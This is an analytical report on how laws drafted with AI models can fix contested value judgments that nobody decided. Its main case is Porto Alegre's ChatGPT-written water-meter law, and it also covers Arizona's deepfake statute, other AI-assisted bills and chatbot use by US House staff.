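# How laws drafted by AI can fix contested value judgments

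## What is a contested value judgment, and where in a law does it sit?

Language models are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that reply in writing to a written request, called a prompt. Legislators, city councils and government agencies have begun to use them to draft laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed the first known AI-written law, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws*. Members of the US Congress now send the House's professional drafters so much AI-written text that checking it may take longer than starting afresh, according to Politico reporting cited in TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026).

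Every law contains choices about what is fair and who should pay. An AI model that drafts a law may make some of those choices before any person has thought about them, and they could then stay in force for years, in many places, without anyone having decided on them. How serious this risk is depends partly on how the law is written, since a person could catch a choice and change it at several points in the process.

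### How laws are drafted and adopted

Only a member of the US Congress can introduce a bill, which is a proposed statute, but the wording mostly comes from other people. The House and the Senate each have a nonpartisan office of legislative counsel, whose professional drafters turn members' proposals into legally workable text. These offices draft most federal legislation, according to the legal scholars Cross and Gluck (2020). Interest groups and executive agencies also supply text, according to *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion 2021), a guide for congressional staff.

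The bill then goes to a committee. At a meeting called a markup, committee members vote on changes and can replace the whole text. This is often the House's main chance to change the wording, because the House considers most bills on the floor under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no floor amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Senators can amend bills much more freely, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. Both chambers must pass identical text, so the wording can change again as they negotiate. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the President does neither and Congress is still in session, the bill becomes law anyway.

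Cities and other local councils pass ordinances, which fewer people read before they pass. Seattle's process is one of the more thorough. Its Law Department reviews a bill before the council takes it up, a committee usually spends two meetings on it, and council staff can draft amendments, according to the City of Seattle's *How a Bill Becomes a Law*. The mayor can sign the bill, veto it or let it take effect unsigned. Small cities have much less review. In Minnesota, a council must post notice ten days before the vote, and a majority of all its members must approve the ordinance. Only some ordinances, such as zoning changes, need a public hearing. State law does not require a lawyer to draft the text, though the League of Minnesota Cities' *A Step-by-Step Guide to Adopting or Amending City Ordinances* strongly recommends consulting one. The League advises cities that do not know where to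 begin to collect samples from other cities and edit them, so copying was an ordinary way to make local law before AI models could write it.

Regulations come from executive agencies, which issue them under powers that a statute grants. A valid regulation binds people and courts to the same extent as a statute. The US sequence, which Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) sets out, runs as follows:

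1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. Anyone may send comments, typically for at least 30 days.
3. The agency reviews the comments, changes the text if it sees reason to, and publishes a final rule with its reasons and its responses. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.

A White House office reviews the more significant rules before the proposal and again before the final version. A court can later strike a rule down, for instance as arbitrary, and Congress can overturn it.

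*A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (Office of the Federal Register, 2013) explains that an agency must base a rule on the evidence and arguments in the record, not on the number of public comments for and against it. The agency can put small changes, and changes that follow logically from the proposal, straight into the final rule, but it may have to publish a second proposal before making a major change. This gives the first draft an advantage, since keeping its wording takes less work than departing from it. For matters it considers routine, an agency can issue a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone submits a substantive objection.

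Language models are now entering the process at the drafting stage, before all of this. At a Department of Transportation demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff that Google's Gemini model could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. One employee told ProPublica that in this vision, the staff's job would be to "proofread this machine product".

The best human drafters used to do something different from proofreading. For much of the postwar period, Ward Hussey, who drafted tax law for the House, questioned committee staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before anyone wrote statutory language. TaxProf Blog argues that prompting a model for bill text largely skips that exchange. But the decline began before AI. The House tax committee stopped working from concepts alone in the mid-1990s, when its chairman began to require legislative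 language before the markup, and outside groups came to supply more of the proposals. It is fairer to compare AI drafts with this later, looser practice, in which text often came first.

### Value judgments, factual errors and drafting errors

A contested value judgment is a choice about what is fair, good or owed to whom, on which informed people disagree and which facts alone cannot settle. A ban on landlords burning their tenants' furniture rests on a value judgment, but hardly anyone contests it. The date on which a lease ended may be bitterly contested, but it is a fact. The following invented clause on rental deposits contains several choices that meet the whole definition:

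> A landlord must return a tenant's deposit within 30 days of the end of the lease, unless the landlord proves damage. "Damage" excludes ordinary wear. A landlord who misses the deadline owes the tenant $500. A deposit still unclaimed after one year belongs to the landlord. If the bank holding the deposit fails, the landlord bears the loss.

Suppose the drafter picked 30 days to match an existing state deadline that is in fact 21 days. That is a factual error, and checking the state statute would reveal it. Suppose instead that the second sentence defined "harm", a word that appears nowhere else in the clause. That is a drafting error, because the text fails to do what its author meant. Courts will sometimes repair such errors, such as a cross-reference to a subsection that does not exist, when the intended meaning is beyond doubt. Otherwise, as Killion explains, they presume that Congress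 meant what it wrote, and they will not rewrite a statute because it is imprecise or has a loophole.

Neither test works on a value judgment. Nobody can look up whether the landlord or the tenant ought to lose when a bank fails. Checking the words against the author's intention doesn't help either if the author never formed one, as happens when a model chose the word and the person using it had no view.

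It is not always clear whether a law's wording reflects a deliberate value judgment. In the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, Congress defined a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who had reported suspected violations only to his company's senior managers sued for retaliation. An appeals court thought the law protected him, partly because another statute required people to report internally first. The Supreme Court reversed in 2018, holding that courts must follow an explicit definition. The definition excluded the employee whether one reads it as a deliberate choice to reward reports to the regulator or as wording whose effect on people like him nobody had thought through.

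A single word can also mix facts and values. European Union law lets businesses sell "only safe products". Writing in *The Loophole* (2025), the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's journal for legislative drafters, Manfred Kohler, who has spent most of his career on European Commission product law, lists what that phrase leaves open. Is the tolerable chance of harm 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and is that per use or per year? Should a more useful product be allowed more risk? Must the maker of a laser hair remover allow for children who play with it as a laser gun? Engineers can measure how often a product injures someone, but more measurement does not settle how often is too often.

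Mauro Zamboni, a law scholar at Stockholm University, proposes dividing the work roughly this way in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). AI may help a legislature gather, compare and communicate knowledge, while elected institutions should continue to balance interests and justify normative choices. The principle seems right to critics and enthusiasts alike, but drafting involves both kinds of work, since choosing "proves" over another verb looks like a matter of wording but also decides who wins.

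### Where value choices sit in legal text

Each row below changes one word or figure in the deposit clause and leaves the rest alone.

| Place in the law | Change | Who gains and who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "tenant" to "occupant" | Lodgers and subtenants gain a claim; landlords owe money to more people |
| Definition | "excludes" to "includes" | Landlords can charge for faded paint; long-staying tenants pay most |
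| Threshold | "30" to "90" | Landlords hold the money two months longer; tenants who need it for their next home go short |
| Who must prove what | "proves" to "alleges" | Landlords win the cases where nobody has evidence; tenants lose them |
| What happens when nobody acts | "belongs to the landlord" to "belongs to the tenant" | Tenants who forget or move abroad keep their claim; landlords lose a windfall |
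| Exception | "proves damage" to "proves breach" | Landlords can keep the deposit of a tenant who had a forbidden cat; that tenant loses it |
| Penalty | "$500" to "$50" | Landlords can treat lateness as a small fee; tenants lose their leverage |
| Who bears a loss | "the landlord bears" to "the tenant bears" | Landlords are safe if the bank fails; tenants lose their savings |

Nearly every version is lawful, grammatical and workable, and each has honest defenders. In the fourth row, the landlord holds the money and could have photographed the flat on the first day, which is a reason to make the landlord prove damage. But a person who lets out one room may have no inventory, and the tenant has gone. Research could show how often each side lies, but not how many tenants should wrongly lose a deposit to spare one landlord an unpaid repair.

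(The sixth row also creates a drafting error, because the clause would go on defining "damage" after it had stopped using the word. A careful reader would spot that at once, and nobody would object to mending it. The shift in favour of landlords is the part that people would argue about.)

Professional drafters know most of the places in a law where contested value judgments sit. The checklist in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) has questions on whom a policy applies to, what exceptions it should have, who will run it, whether to use incentives or punishments, whether penalties should be civil or criminal, and when it should start. It has no question on who must prove what, or on who bears a loss that is nobody's fault. The guide also explains how small words can change a law's meaning. A definition with "means" is a closed list,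 while one with "includes" is open. "Shall" imposes a duty, while "may" gives permission.

A single word in an exception can decide people's rights decades later. In 1974 Congress exempted from overtime pay any "salesman, partsman, or mechanic" at a car dealership who mainly sells or services cars. In 2018 the Supreme Court considered whether this covered service advisors, the staff who talk to customers about repairs. It consulted dictionaries from around the time of the law and held that a service advisor is a salesman, so the advisors had no right to overtime pay.

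A contested value judgment can also sit in the legal form of a benefit. Wade Ballou, who headed the House drafting office from 2016 to 2024, gave Politico the example of whether money should be provided as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, and expected AI to miss the difference. The choice partly determines who gets the money. A deduction reduces taxable income, so it is worth more to people who pay a higher rate, while a grant can reach people who owe no tax.

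Omissions in a law also affect who gains and who loses. If the deposit clause had no penalty, tenants would still have their right on paper, but landlords would have less reason to honor it. Unless Congress provides otherwise, a federal law takes effect the day it is enacted and stays in force until Congress repeals or amends it, so leaving out an end date is in effect choosing to make the law permanent.

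Missing provisions are also harder to spot than bad ones. Roy Lee, a government drafter in Guernsey, describes in *The Loophole* how he asked a language model for a law banning XL Bully dogs. The draft looked credible and he found no obvious errors, but he had no way to see what the model had left out. Lee later asked 12 models which policy questions he would need to settle before drafting a law on citizens' assemblies, bodies of ordinary people who advise on policy. From their answers he compiled 65 questions. Some are administrative, but others are clearly about values, such as whether to pay the members, how young they may be, and whether interest groups should have seats. The models together raised 71 topics, and the best single model raised 42. The models were from around 2024 and Lee did the scoring himself, but the exercise gives an idea of how many decisions one modest law contains.

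### The claim in four links

The claim that AI drafting fixes contested value judgments without anyone deciding them has four links:

1. **A model supplies a value choice.** The prompt is silent on some disputed point and the model fills it in, perhaps with an unrequested provision, meaning a rule that the person writing the prompt did not ask for.
2. **Reviewers let it pass.** The sponsor, the lawyers, the committee and the public read the draft, or part of it, and the choice survives.
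3. **Enactment hardens it.** Once the text is law, changing it takes more effort than changing the draft would have, because of legislative inertia (the tendency of enacted law to stay as it is) and because courts build precedent on its words.
4. **Copying spreads it.** Other places adopt the same text, or put similar prompts to similar models and get similar choices back.

Any of the links can fail. A careful prompt may settle the point in advance, or the model may leave it blank. One staff member recalled that the document Gemini produced at the Transportation Department demonstration lacked the actual text of the regulation. A reviewer may notice the choice and strike it out, or notice it and agree with it. If the reviewer agrees, a person has made the decision, so the claim is false for that provision even though the model wrote the words. After enactment, a council that dislikes the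 result may amend it within the year, and the next city may write its own rule.

The first three links are enough to fix a choice in one place if they all hold for the same provision, and the fourth determines how far the effect reaches. Suppose, as an illustration, that each of the first three held half the time, independently of the others. Only one in eight disputed choices would then be fixed, but that would still be a lot of law if models drafted thousands of bills.

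Each link needs its own evidence. An experiment in which models tend to side with tenants would be evidence about the first link, but not about whether a city attorney would notice. A study of inattentive reviewers would not show whether the provisions they missed were hard to repeal. A clause may have gone unchanged for twenty years because nobody could get the votes to change it, or because most people thought it fair.

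## What did ChatGPT add to the Porto Alegre water-meter law?

In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT in one sentence to write a municipal bill. The bill was to originate in the council, not with the mayor, and prohibit the city's water department from charging property owners to replace stolen water meters. ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, returned eight articles and a written justification. Most of this text became law less than six months later.

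Porto Alegre's city council (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre) has published the prompt, the model's draft and its own drafting section's revision side by side, so anyone can see where each choice came from. The table below compares the draft with the text the mayor signed on 23 November 2023, the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023). "The department" is DMAE, the municipal water and sewage department.

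| Subject | In the prompt? | GPT-3.5's draft | Complementary Law 993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on charging | Yes | The department may not charge the property owner for replacing a stolen meter | The department may not charge the user of the service |
| Who pays instead | Implied | The department replaces the meter and pays for it | The department is "entirely" responsible for the cost of installing and maintaining a new one |
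| Reporting | No | The owner must report the theft immediately, with all necessary information | The user must do the same |
| Deadline | No | The department has at most 30 days from the report to replace the meter | The same 30 days |
| Lateness | No | If the department misses the deadline, the owner owes no water bills for the period without a meter | If it misses the deadline, the department may not charge for periods without metering |
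| Negligence | No | The department may charge an owner whose proven negligence over security led to the theft | The department shall charge only where there is proof that the user negligently failed to take adequate security measures |
| Further rules | No | The department may issue rules on how to apply the law | Deleted |
| Start | No | On publication | On publication |

Rosário himself made the main choice, that the victim of the theft should not pay. ChatGPT added the reporting duty, the deadline, the free water and the negligence charge without being asked, and all four became law.

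### What the four additions decide

The duty to report is mostly administrative, since the department can't replace a meter it doesn't know is missing. But the household must act "immediately" while the department has a month, and the law doesn't specify what happens to a household that reports late. The user has this duty "for the purposes of compliance with this article". A strict official could read that phrase as making the report a condition of the free meter, while a lenient one could read it as a request. Someone who comes home after three weeks away to find the meter gone might be given a free replacement or refused one. The underlying disagreement is about how diligent a theft victim must be before everyone else shares the loss.

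The 30-day limit has no visible source. Rosário, who refers to the chatbot as "she", told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that To Vima republished, "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!" He had asked the department for help with the bill and got no reply, and the model's justification contains no estimate of the cost of faster or slower service. A ten-day limit would require the department to keep more meters and crews ready, at its customers' expense, while a 90-day limit would be cheaper but could leave households waiting longer.

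The boldest addition is free water when the department misses the deadline for fitting a new meter. The model could have let the department bill a household for its average past use, or made a late department pay a fixed sum. Under its rule, the department loses the revenue, other customers or the city budget eventually make up the difference, and the household that uses the most water gains the most. On the most literal reading, fitting the meter on day 31 instead of day 30 would cost the department the whole month's bill. The text doesn't rule out a narrower reading, in which only the days after the deadline are free.

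The justification's reason for the deadline fits badly with this remedy. The deadline is meant to keep the owner from going for long "without access to drinking water", which assumes that a theft cuts off the supply. But free water helps much only if the supply keeps running unmetered. Either may happen, depending on what the thief does to the pipe and whether the department fits a bypass. The two cases call for different remedies, because a household without water needs its supply restored more than it needs a waived bill.

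The negligence charge added by the model weakens what Rosário asked for, since his prompt described a ban with no exceptions. The justification presents the exception as a way to make people aware that they need to protect the equipment. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the household is closest to the meter and will take less care if a new one is always free. But one can also argue that the thief is at fault, and that a household with money for a locked cage is less likely to count as negligent than one without. Neither the draft nor the law defines "adequate" security measures. Requiring proof of negligence does help the household, presumably because the department must provide it, much as the word "proves" helped the tenant in the deposit clause.

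Among the additions, the deadline and the free water help households, while the reporting duty and the negligence charge help the department. One draft is too little to show a political slant, and this one reads more like an ordinary compromise in consumer law. A bill in Rio de Janeiro, which Correio da Manhã (2026) described in August, would also make consumers pay only when there is proof that they caused the damage. It covers more than Porto Alegre's law, including wear, manufacturing defects, robbery and damage by other people. But its penalty is a warning, then a fine of roughly R$4,960 to R$49,600, which would go to a public fund and not to the household that waited. So the fault rule may be one that many drafters would choose, while free water was one option among several.

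### The model's case against the old charge

GPT-3.5 also wrote the argument for the policy. It wrote that making owners pay for a stolen meter "can be unfair", because the department is responsible for the security of public property. It added that the new law would spare "owners who already pay their water bills regularly" an unfair burden, and that if the department is late, "it is fair" that the owner should not pay for water.

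The premise about responsibility conflicted with how the courts had ruled. In the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023), a preliminary legal opinion on the bill, the council's attorney wrote that responsibility normally falls on the user, who has a duty to look after equipment in their care. The attorney cited three state court rulings from 2019 to 2021, and added that nothing seemed to prevent the council from transferring the responsibility to the city by law. So the model had described a duty that the bill would have to create as one the department already had.

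A better argument for the law was that a household that loses its meter faces the whole cost at once, while the department can spread it over all its customers. Porto Alegre had done something like this in 1988, when an amendment by the city government, the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre, listed meter replacement among the costs that the minimum water bill covers. A person who knew the city's water code might have made that argument. The argument on the record rests on a mistaken, or at least doubtful, account of who was responsible, and Rosário submitted it under his own name.

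### What the human drafters changed

Rosário's office pasted the model's text into the council's electronic system on 7 June without changing a word. The justification broke off mid-sentence because the model hit its length limit. The unfinished sentence began "In proven cases of negligence, the DMAE", so it was about the exception Rosário had not asked for. He did not notice the gap until the council's drafting section pointed it out, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT*. On 21 June his office sent a complete justification, also from ChatGPT.

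Two days later the drafting section reported that it had corrected the spelling and adapted the bill to "the best legislative technique", but several of its changes went further.

It replaced "owner" with "user of the service". Like turning "tenant" into "occupant" in the deposit clause, this alters who has the right. There was a sensible reason for the change. Another amendment to the water code, the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 979* (2023), took effect that July and made water bills always the user's responsibility. For the article on water connections, it defined the user as the owner or anyone else in possession of the property who actually receives the water. On that understanding, a tenant who pays the water bill gets the free replacement, which the model's wording would have denied. The tenant also takes on the duty to report the theft and the risk of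 paying for poor security, even if the meter is on the landlord's wall and a lock would need the landlord's consent.

The enacted law changed ChatGPT's "may charge" to "shall charge only" in the negligence rule. The new wording protects careful users more clearly because it states that negligence is the only ground for a charge. It also removes the word that gave the department discretion. An official could clearly have let a careless pensioner off under ChatGPT's version. The official might still be able to do so under the enacted version, but would have less support in its wording.

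ChatGPT also deleted the article that let the department issue further rules. Brazilian mayors can generally issue decrees to carry out a law, so drafters often cut such articles as unnecessary, and the deletion may have little practical effect. But the article was the only part of the draft that identified who might later define "adequate" security.

The drafting section also turned the freestanding bill into a new Article 20-A of Complementary Law 170 of 1987, the city's water code, where a lawyer would look for the rule. The drafters may have had little choice, since the code already contained the rules on water connections. But a complementary law needs an absolute majority, which is 19 votes in the 36-member council, regardless of how many members vote. This change of form therefore made the model's provisions somewhat harder to pass and, presumably, somewhat harder to remove.

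According to the council's comparison, the drafting section did not change the model's justification, but the version filed with the bill differs slightly. The last paragraph of the bill's explanatory statement (Rosário 2023, *Exposição de Motivos*) promises to protect "users of the service", where the model had written "property owners". The opening paragraph still refers to owners, and the passage on negligence still states that the department "may" charge. On these two points, anyone who consults the statement to learn what the council meant will find the model's policy instead of the one the council enacted.

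Most press coverage missed all of this. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, an Associated Press story by Jeantet and Savarese, correctly reported that Rosário presented the proposal "without making a single change". The Wall Street Journal wrongly reported that he put the bill to a vote exactly as ChatGPT had written it, when the council voted on the drafting section's version. Professional drafters went through every article, and their edits affected who benefits and when the department may charge, but the four unrequested provisions remained. The drafters' job was to make the bill work as law, and a 30-day deadline can be legally sound even if nobody has considered whether it is a good choice.

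### A bill chosen to be boring

Two legal reviews followed. In July, the attorney wrote that the opinion did not address the merits, which only the councillors may decide. The Constitution and Justice Committee's rapporteur noted in the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* that the committee may consider only whether a proposal is constitutional, lawful and in line with the council's rules. The committee approved her opinion by seven votes to none on 22 August, with Rosário, its vice-chair, among the seven. Assessing the value choices was not the job of either review, so the reviews are not evidence that lawyers overlooked those choices.

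In October the council passed the bill unanimously, after several committees had examined it, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*. Five councillors signed the final text, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Redação Final* (2023), later that month. Its operative wording is the same as the drafting section's wording of 23 June, so the deadline, the remedy and the negligence test did not change in four months of review.

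Six days after the law took effect, Rosário revealed that he had used ChatGPT to write the bill. He told the Associated Press, in a story that Fox News carried, that if he had said so earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". Futurism reported that he thought it would be "unfair to the population" to risk losing the measure only because an AI had written it. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, called the use of AI "a dangerous precedent" and worried that more complex laws with other kinds of impact might follow. Another councillor, João Bosco Vaz, called for the law to be revoked because he thought Rosário should have talked to his colleagues first. In these reports, they objected to the method but not to free water or the negligence charge.

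The free-water rule is a poor example of a value choice that nobody made. Rosário hid ChatGPT's role, but Article 20-A is only four short paragraphs, and any councillor who read them would have seen the rule. Rosário certainly saw it and decided to keep it, even if the decision took him seconds. He said he liked the idea and kept it "even though it wasn't mine", according to Global Voices, which took the remark from the news site Matinal Jornalismo.

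The negligence charge is a better example because it limits what Rosário set out to do more than any other provision. He also failed to notice that half of the sentence about it was missing. In the interviews he talked about the deadline and the free water, which he found clever. He and the rest of the council may have read the exception and approved of it, but there is no sign in the published documents that anyone weighed it.

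It is hard to generalize from this case to other lawmaking. Rosário deliberately chose a dull subject because he thought it would pass easily. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how closely a council would read an AI-drafted bill on rents or policing, where opponents would have a reason to look for bad clauses. There is also only one draft, from a now outdated model, and no draft by Rosário's own staff to compare it with. His staff might well have taken a similar deadline from another city's law.

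On the other hand, much local law covers subjects as dull as this one. If unrequested provisions survive mainly when nobody is fighting over the bill, they would accumulate in small ordinances that few people read. The Porto Alegre council had a drafting section, an attorney and committees, much more than many small cities have.

### The clause since 2023

Article 20-A still appears to be in force as the mayor signed it. The Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 1002* (2023), signed on 27 December, barely a month after the water-meter law, changed about ten articles of the water code but not this one. The December law may conflict with Article 20-A, though, because it sets a minimum bill equal to the price of four cubic metres of water and states no exception for households whose stolen meter the department was late to replace. A lawyer would probably argue that the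 specific rule on stolen meters prevails over the general one on minimum bills, but the council did not state this in the law, and it is unclear whether any court has had to rule on the article.

The clause gets some use, or at least could. Thieves took 505 meters in 2026, according to *Dmae registra aumento de casos de furtos em hidrômetros*, a November report in the Correio do Povo on rising thefts. That is few enough that the city can absorb the cost without much trouble and no large group has a reason to campaign for a change.

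A plan to hand part of the water service to a private company may be a bigger test. The Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei nº 14.370* (2025) authorises the mayor to grant a concession for sanitation services, while the department keeps the raw water collection and treatment it already runs. The law has rules on tariffs, emergency supply and discounts for poor households, but none on stolen meters. Its rules on interruptions also differ from the model's, because the company must provide emergency water but may bill for it at the normal price.

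Article 20-A names the department as the party that must pay for the new meter, meet the 30-day deadline and forgo the revenue if it is late. Under the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei 14194*, a 2025 law, the department keeps its responsibilities except where the city delegates the services. If a company takes over the meters, it could argue that a rule addressed to the department does not bind it. The city could argue that the company inherits the department's obligations along with its customers, or could put the rule in the contract. A company that accepted the 30-day deadline would probably want a higher price, so someone would have to work out the cost of the deadline for the first time.

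The concession was still at the design stage in June 2026, according to the Correio do Povo's *Sete meses após sanção, concessão parcial do Dmae segue em fase de modelagem*, and the city expected to open bidding in the first half of 2027.

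## Where else is AI being used to write or revise law?

Outside Porto Alegre, the clearest case of AI-written text in binding law is a definition in an Arizona statute on deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice. Legislators in several US states and in Congress have introduced texts that they say an AI model helped write. Staff in the US House of Representatives use chatbots so routinely that it is hard to know which provisions came from one. Government agencies have larger goals, such as eliminating half of all US federal regulations, but much less is known about their results than about their targets.

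### Arizona's definition of a deepfake

In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a Republican member of the Arizona House, was writing a bill that would let candidates and other citizens go to court over deepfakes of themselves. He struggled with the technical terms, so he asked ChatGPT to define a deepfake, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Used to Write Part of Arizona State Law on Deepfakes* (2024), citing the Guardian. He said several lawyers then reviewed the wording. Governor Katie Hobbs signed the bill without knowing AI had written any of it, her spokesperson said in KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024).

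A person who wins under this law usually gets only a court's declaration that the recording is a "digital impersonation", the law's term for a deepfake. The version that the Senate sent back for the final vote, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2394* (2024), sets five requirements, all of which a recording must meet:

- (a) Someone used "deep generative methods and artificial intelligence techniques" to replace or simulate a person's likeness or voice.
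- (b) Its creator intended to deceive, or to lead reasonable people to believe that it was authentic.
- (c) It would lead reasonable people to believe that the person really said or did what it depicts.
- (d) It is not commentary, parody, satire, criticism or artistic expression.
- (e) The person it imitates neither made it nor consented to it.

Kolodin said ChatGPT's part "probably got fiddled with the least", and that he, "the human", added the protections for satire and criticism. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2394*, the bill as he introduced it, has the same wording for (a) and (b). So ChatGPT very probably wrote (a), and Kolodin wrote the exceptions in (d). It is unclear from his account who wrote the rest.

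Requirement (a) is technical, but it affects who can sue. A candidate has a claim if someone clones her voice with AI, but not if a mimic copies it, even if the two recordings sound identical. The limit is reasonable, since a law that also covered mimics and ordinary editing would restrict much more speech. Kolodin set out to regulate deepfakes, so he presumably wanted this limit.

The intent requirement in (b) is more interesting, because the person suing must prove it even when the creator is anonymous. Suppose a software company clones a candidate's voice for a demonstration, and a stranger removes the label and posts the clip as real. The candidate might lose a suit against the company even though the clip fooled the public, because the company did not mean to deceive anyone. If ChatGPT supplied this requirement, it did so without being asked, since Kolodin said he wanted help with the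 technology. But he may have written it himself to protect speech. He told the Guardian that deepfakes "have a legitimate role to play in our political discourse".

Requirement (c) leaves candidates without a remedy when a fake fools only careless viewers. Kolodin defended the law by pointing to a fake clip in which President Biden seemed to bring back the military draft. He called the clip poor quality, though some people took it seriously and users shared it about 2.5 million times. A court might well find that no reasonable viewer would believe the clip, and then it would not count as a digital impersonation.

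Arizona's legislators made other substantial changes to the bill. Under the introduced version, a satirical clip could count as a digital impersonation if reasonable viewers would take it for a real recording. The final version excludes satire even if viewers would think it was real. This helps satirists, and perhaps also campaigners who can describe a fake attack as criticism. The legislature also raised the standard of proof for a quick preliminary ruling from "more likely than not" to "clear and convincing evidence", which favours publishers, and protected online platforms from suits over what other people post.

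So people in the legislature considered who should have to prove what, and they still left (a) and (b) unchanged. This is better evidence of review than there is from Porto Alegre, where the operative wording did not change after the drafting section finished. The Arizona bill was nearly as uncontroversial as the one in Porto Alegre, though. The Arizona House of Representatives' vote count shows opposition only in a Senate committee, which approved the bill 5–2. The House passed the bill 55–0, the Senate passed it 29–0, and the House passed the final version 57–0.

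### Bills that lawmakers introduced with AI's help

Most of the other known AI-written bills are from 2023, and their sponsors publicized them as experiments. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that Congressman Ted Lieu had ChatGPT write a resolution supporting Congress's focus on AI and called it the first federal legislation written by AI. Such a resolution is not binding. Another California congressman, Ro Khanna, said he drafted portions of federal legislation with ChatGPT the same year, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026). California's own legislators adopted an AI-drafted resolution in August 2023, which KJZZ describes as essentially a statement.

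In Massachusetts, state senator Barry Finegold introduced a bill that, according to its title, he had drafted with the help of ChatGPT. It would have required companies that run large generative AI models to register with the state attorney general, Governing reported. The attorney general would have kept a public registry, written regulations and been able to sue violators. The last section of the published bill holds the human authors responsible for any errors but does not identify the provisions that ChatGPT wrote, so readers cannot tell whether the choice of registration over, say, a licence or a safety test came from Finegold, his staff or the model.

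Finegold thought the technology was not ready to write laws without help, according to Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills*. His bill did not pass on its own, and in December 2023 it was attached to a new draft (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2023). That draft had little time left to pass when Hersey interviewed him in October 2024 for *AI tools are being asked to draft laws*.

AI had a bigger role in a New York bill, choosing the subject as well as the words. Assembly member Clyde Vanel and his staff asked Auto-GPT, an application that uses the same technology as ChatGPT but can carry out more advanced tasks, to devise legislation that would fill gaps in state law. It produced a bill requiring landlords to give tenants a copy of their lease on written request. City & State (2023) reported that Vanel was not sure how it arrived at that idea. According to the bill's disclosure,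 which Gizmodo reprinted, AI researched and wrote both the bill and its memo, and humans reviewed and refined them.

Few people would object to giving tenants a copy of their lease, but the choice to work on that problem rather than another is more contestable. A legislature can pass only so many housing bills in a year, and a tenant facing eviction might have preferred a bill that addressed a different gap in the law. Vanel made the final decision to go ahead with the subject, but it was apparently the only option he was given.

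The bill went to the housing committee and did not pass. The New York State Assembly lists a later bill by Vanel on the same subject. According to LegiPlex's *Clyde Vanel 2025-2026 Regular Session*, he introduced it in March 2025, and it gives landlords 30 days to hand over the copy. Porto Alegre has the same limit, but 30 days is such a common legal deadline that the match is only weak evidence of where Vanel's limit came from.

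These early bills are poor evidence of how legislators ordinarily use AI. Bill Kramer, who tracks AI legislation at the government relations company MultiState, told KJZZ in 2024 that most AI-drafted legislation so far was a "gimmick" that lawmakers introduced for visibility and friendly press coverage. A sponsor who advertises that AI wrote a bill expects journalists to read it, and so has more reason to check it carefully than a legislator who uses AI to save time and does not mention it.

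This second use is probably common. The US has more than 7,500 state legislators, and they often have to write their own bills. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation, according to a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. It is not clear which of her provisions began as a model's suggestions.

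Some legislators use the models more for research than for wording. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, told McQue that she asked AI tools how other states protect the personal data they hold. The answers pointed her to a California law, the State Information Practices Act. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on that law. She also uploads draft provisions to get suggestions, and asks another person to review the results. The AI tools influenced which law she based her bill on, but she could read that law and ask people who knew its history.

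Kolodin told Hersey that ChatGPT was better at writing new text than at amending old law, because it handled "strikeouts" (the crossed-out words that mark deletions) poorly. Later models are much more capable, so this limit may be gone. If it persists, it would matter for value choices, because the drafter of a new law must choose all its definitions and thresholds, while an amendment inherits most of them from existing law.

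### The US House of Representatives

Both chambers of Congress allow members and staff to use chatbots for official work. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and staff now use roughly half of them. One Republican aide told the Post that he uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills.

House guidance does not allow AI to finalize legislation, so a model may help write a bill as long as a person handles the text last. This is a weak safeguard for value choices, because a staffer who reads a draft once and changes nothing would seem to comply. Most of the staffers the Post interviewed said they did not know the rules, and nobody could name anyone the House or Senate had disciplined for breaking them. In June 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill with the words "Claude responded" still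 in its first line. Luna said AI had written only the summary, not the amendment.

Many AI drafts go to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan staff draft legislation. For its August 2026 report, Politico interviewed eight current and former officials familiar with the office's work, who described problems such as false citations to existing statutes and flawed definitions of "state". A person who works with the office said that tribal nations and the District of Columbia can lose access to federal money when a bill's definition covers just the 50 states, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

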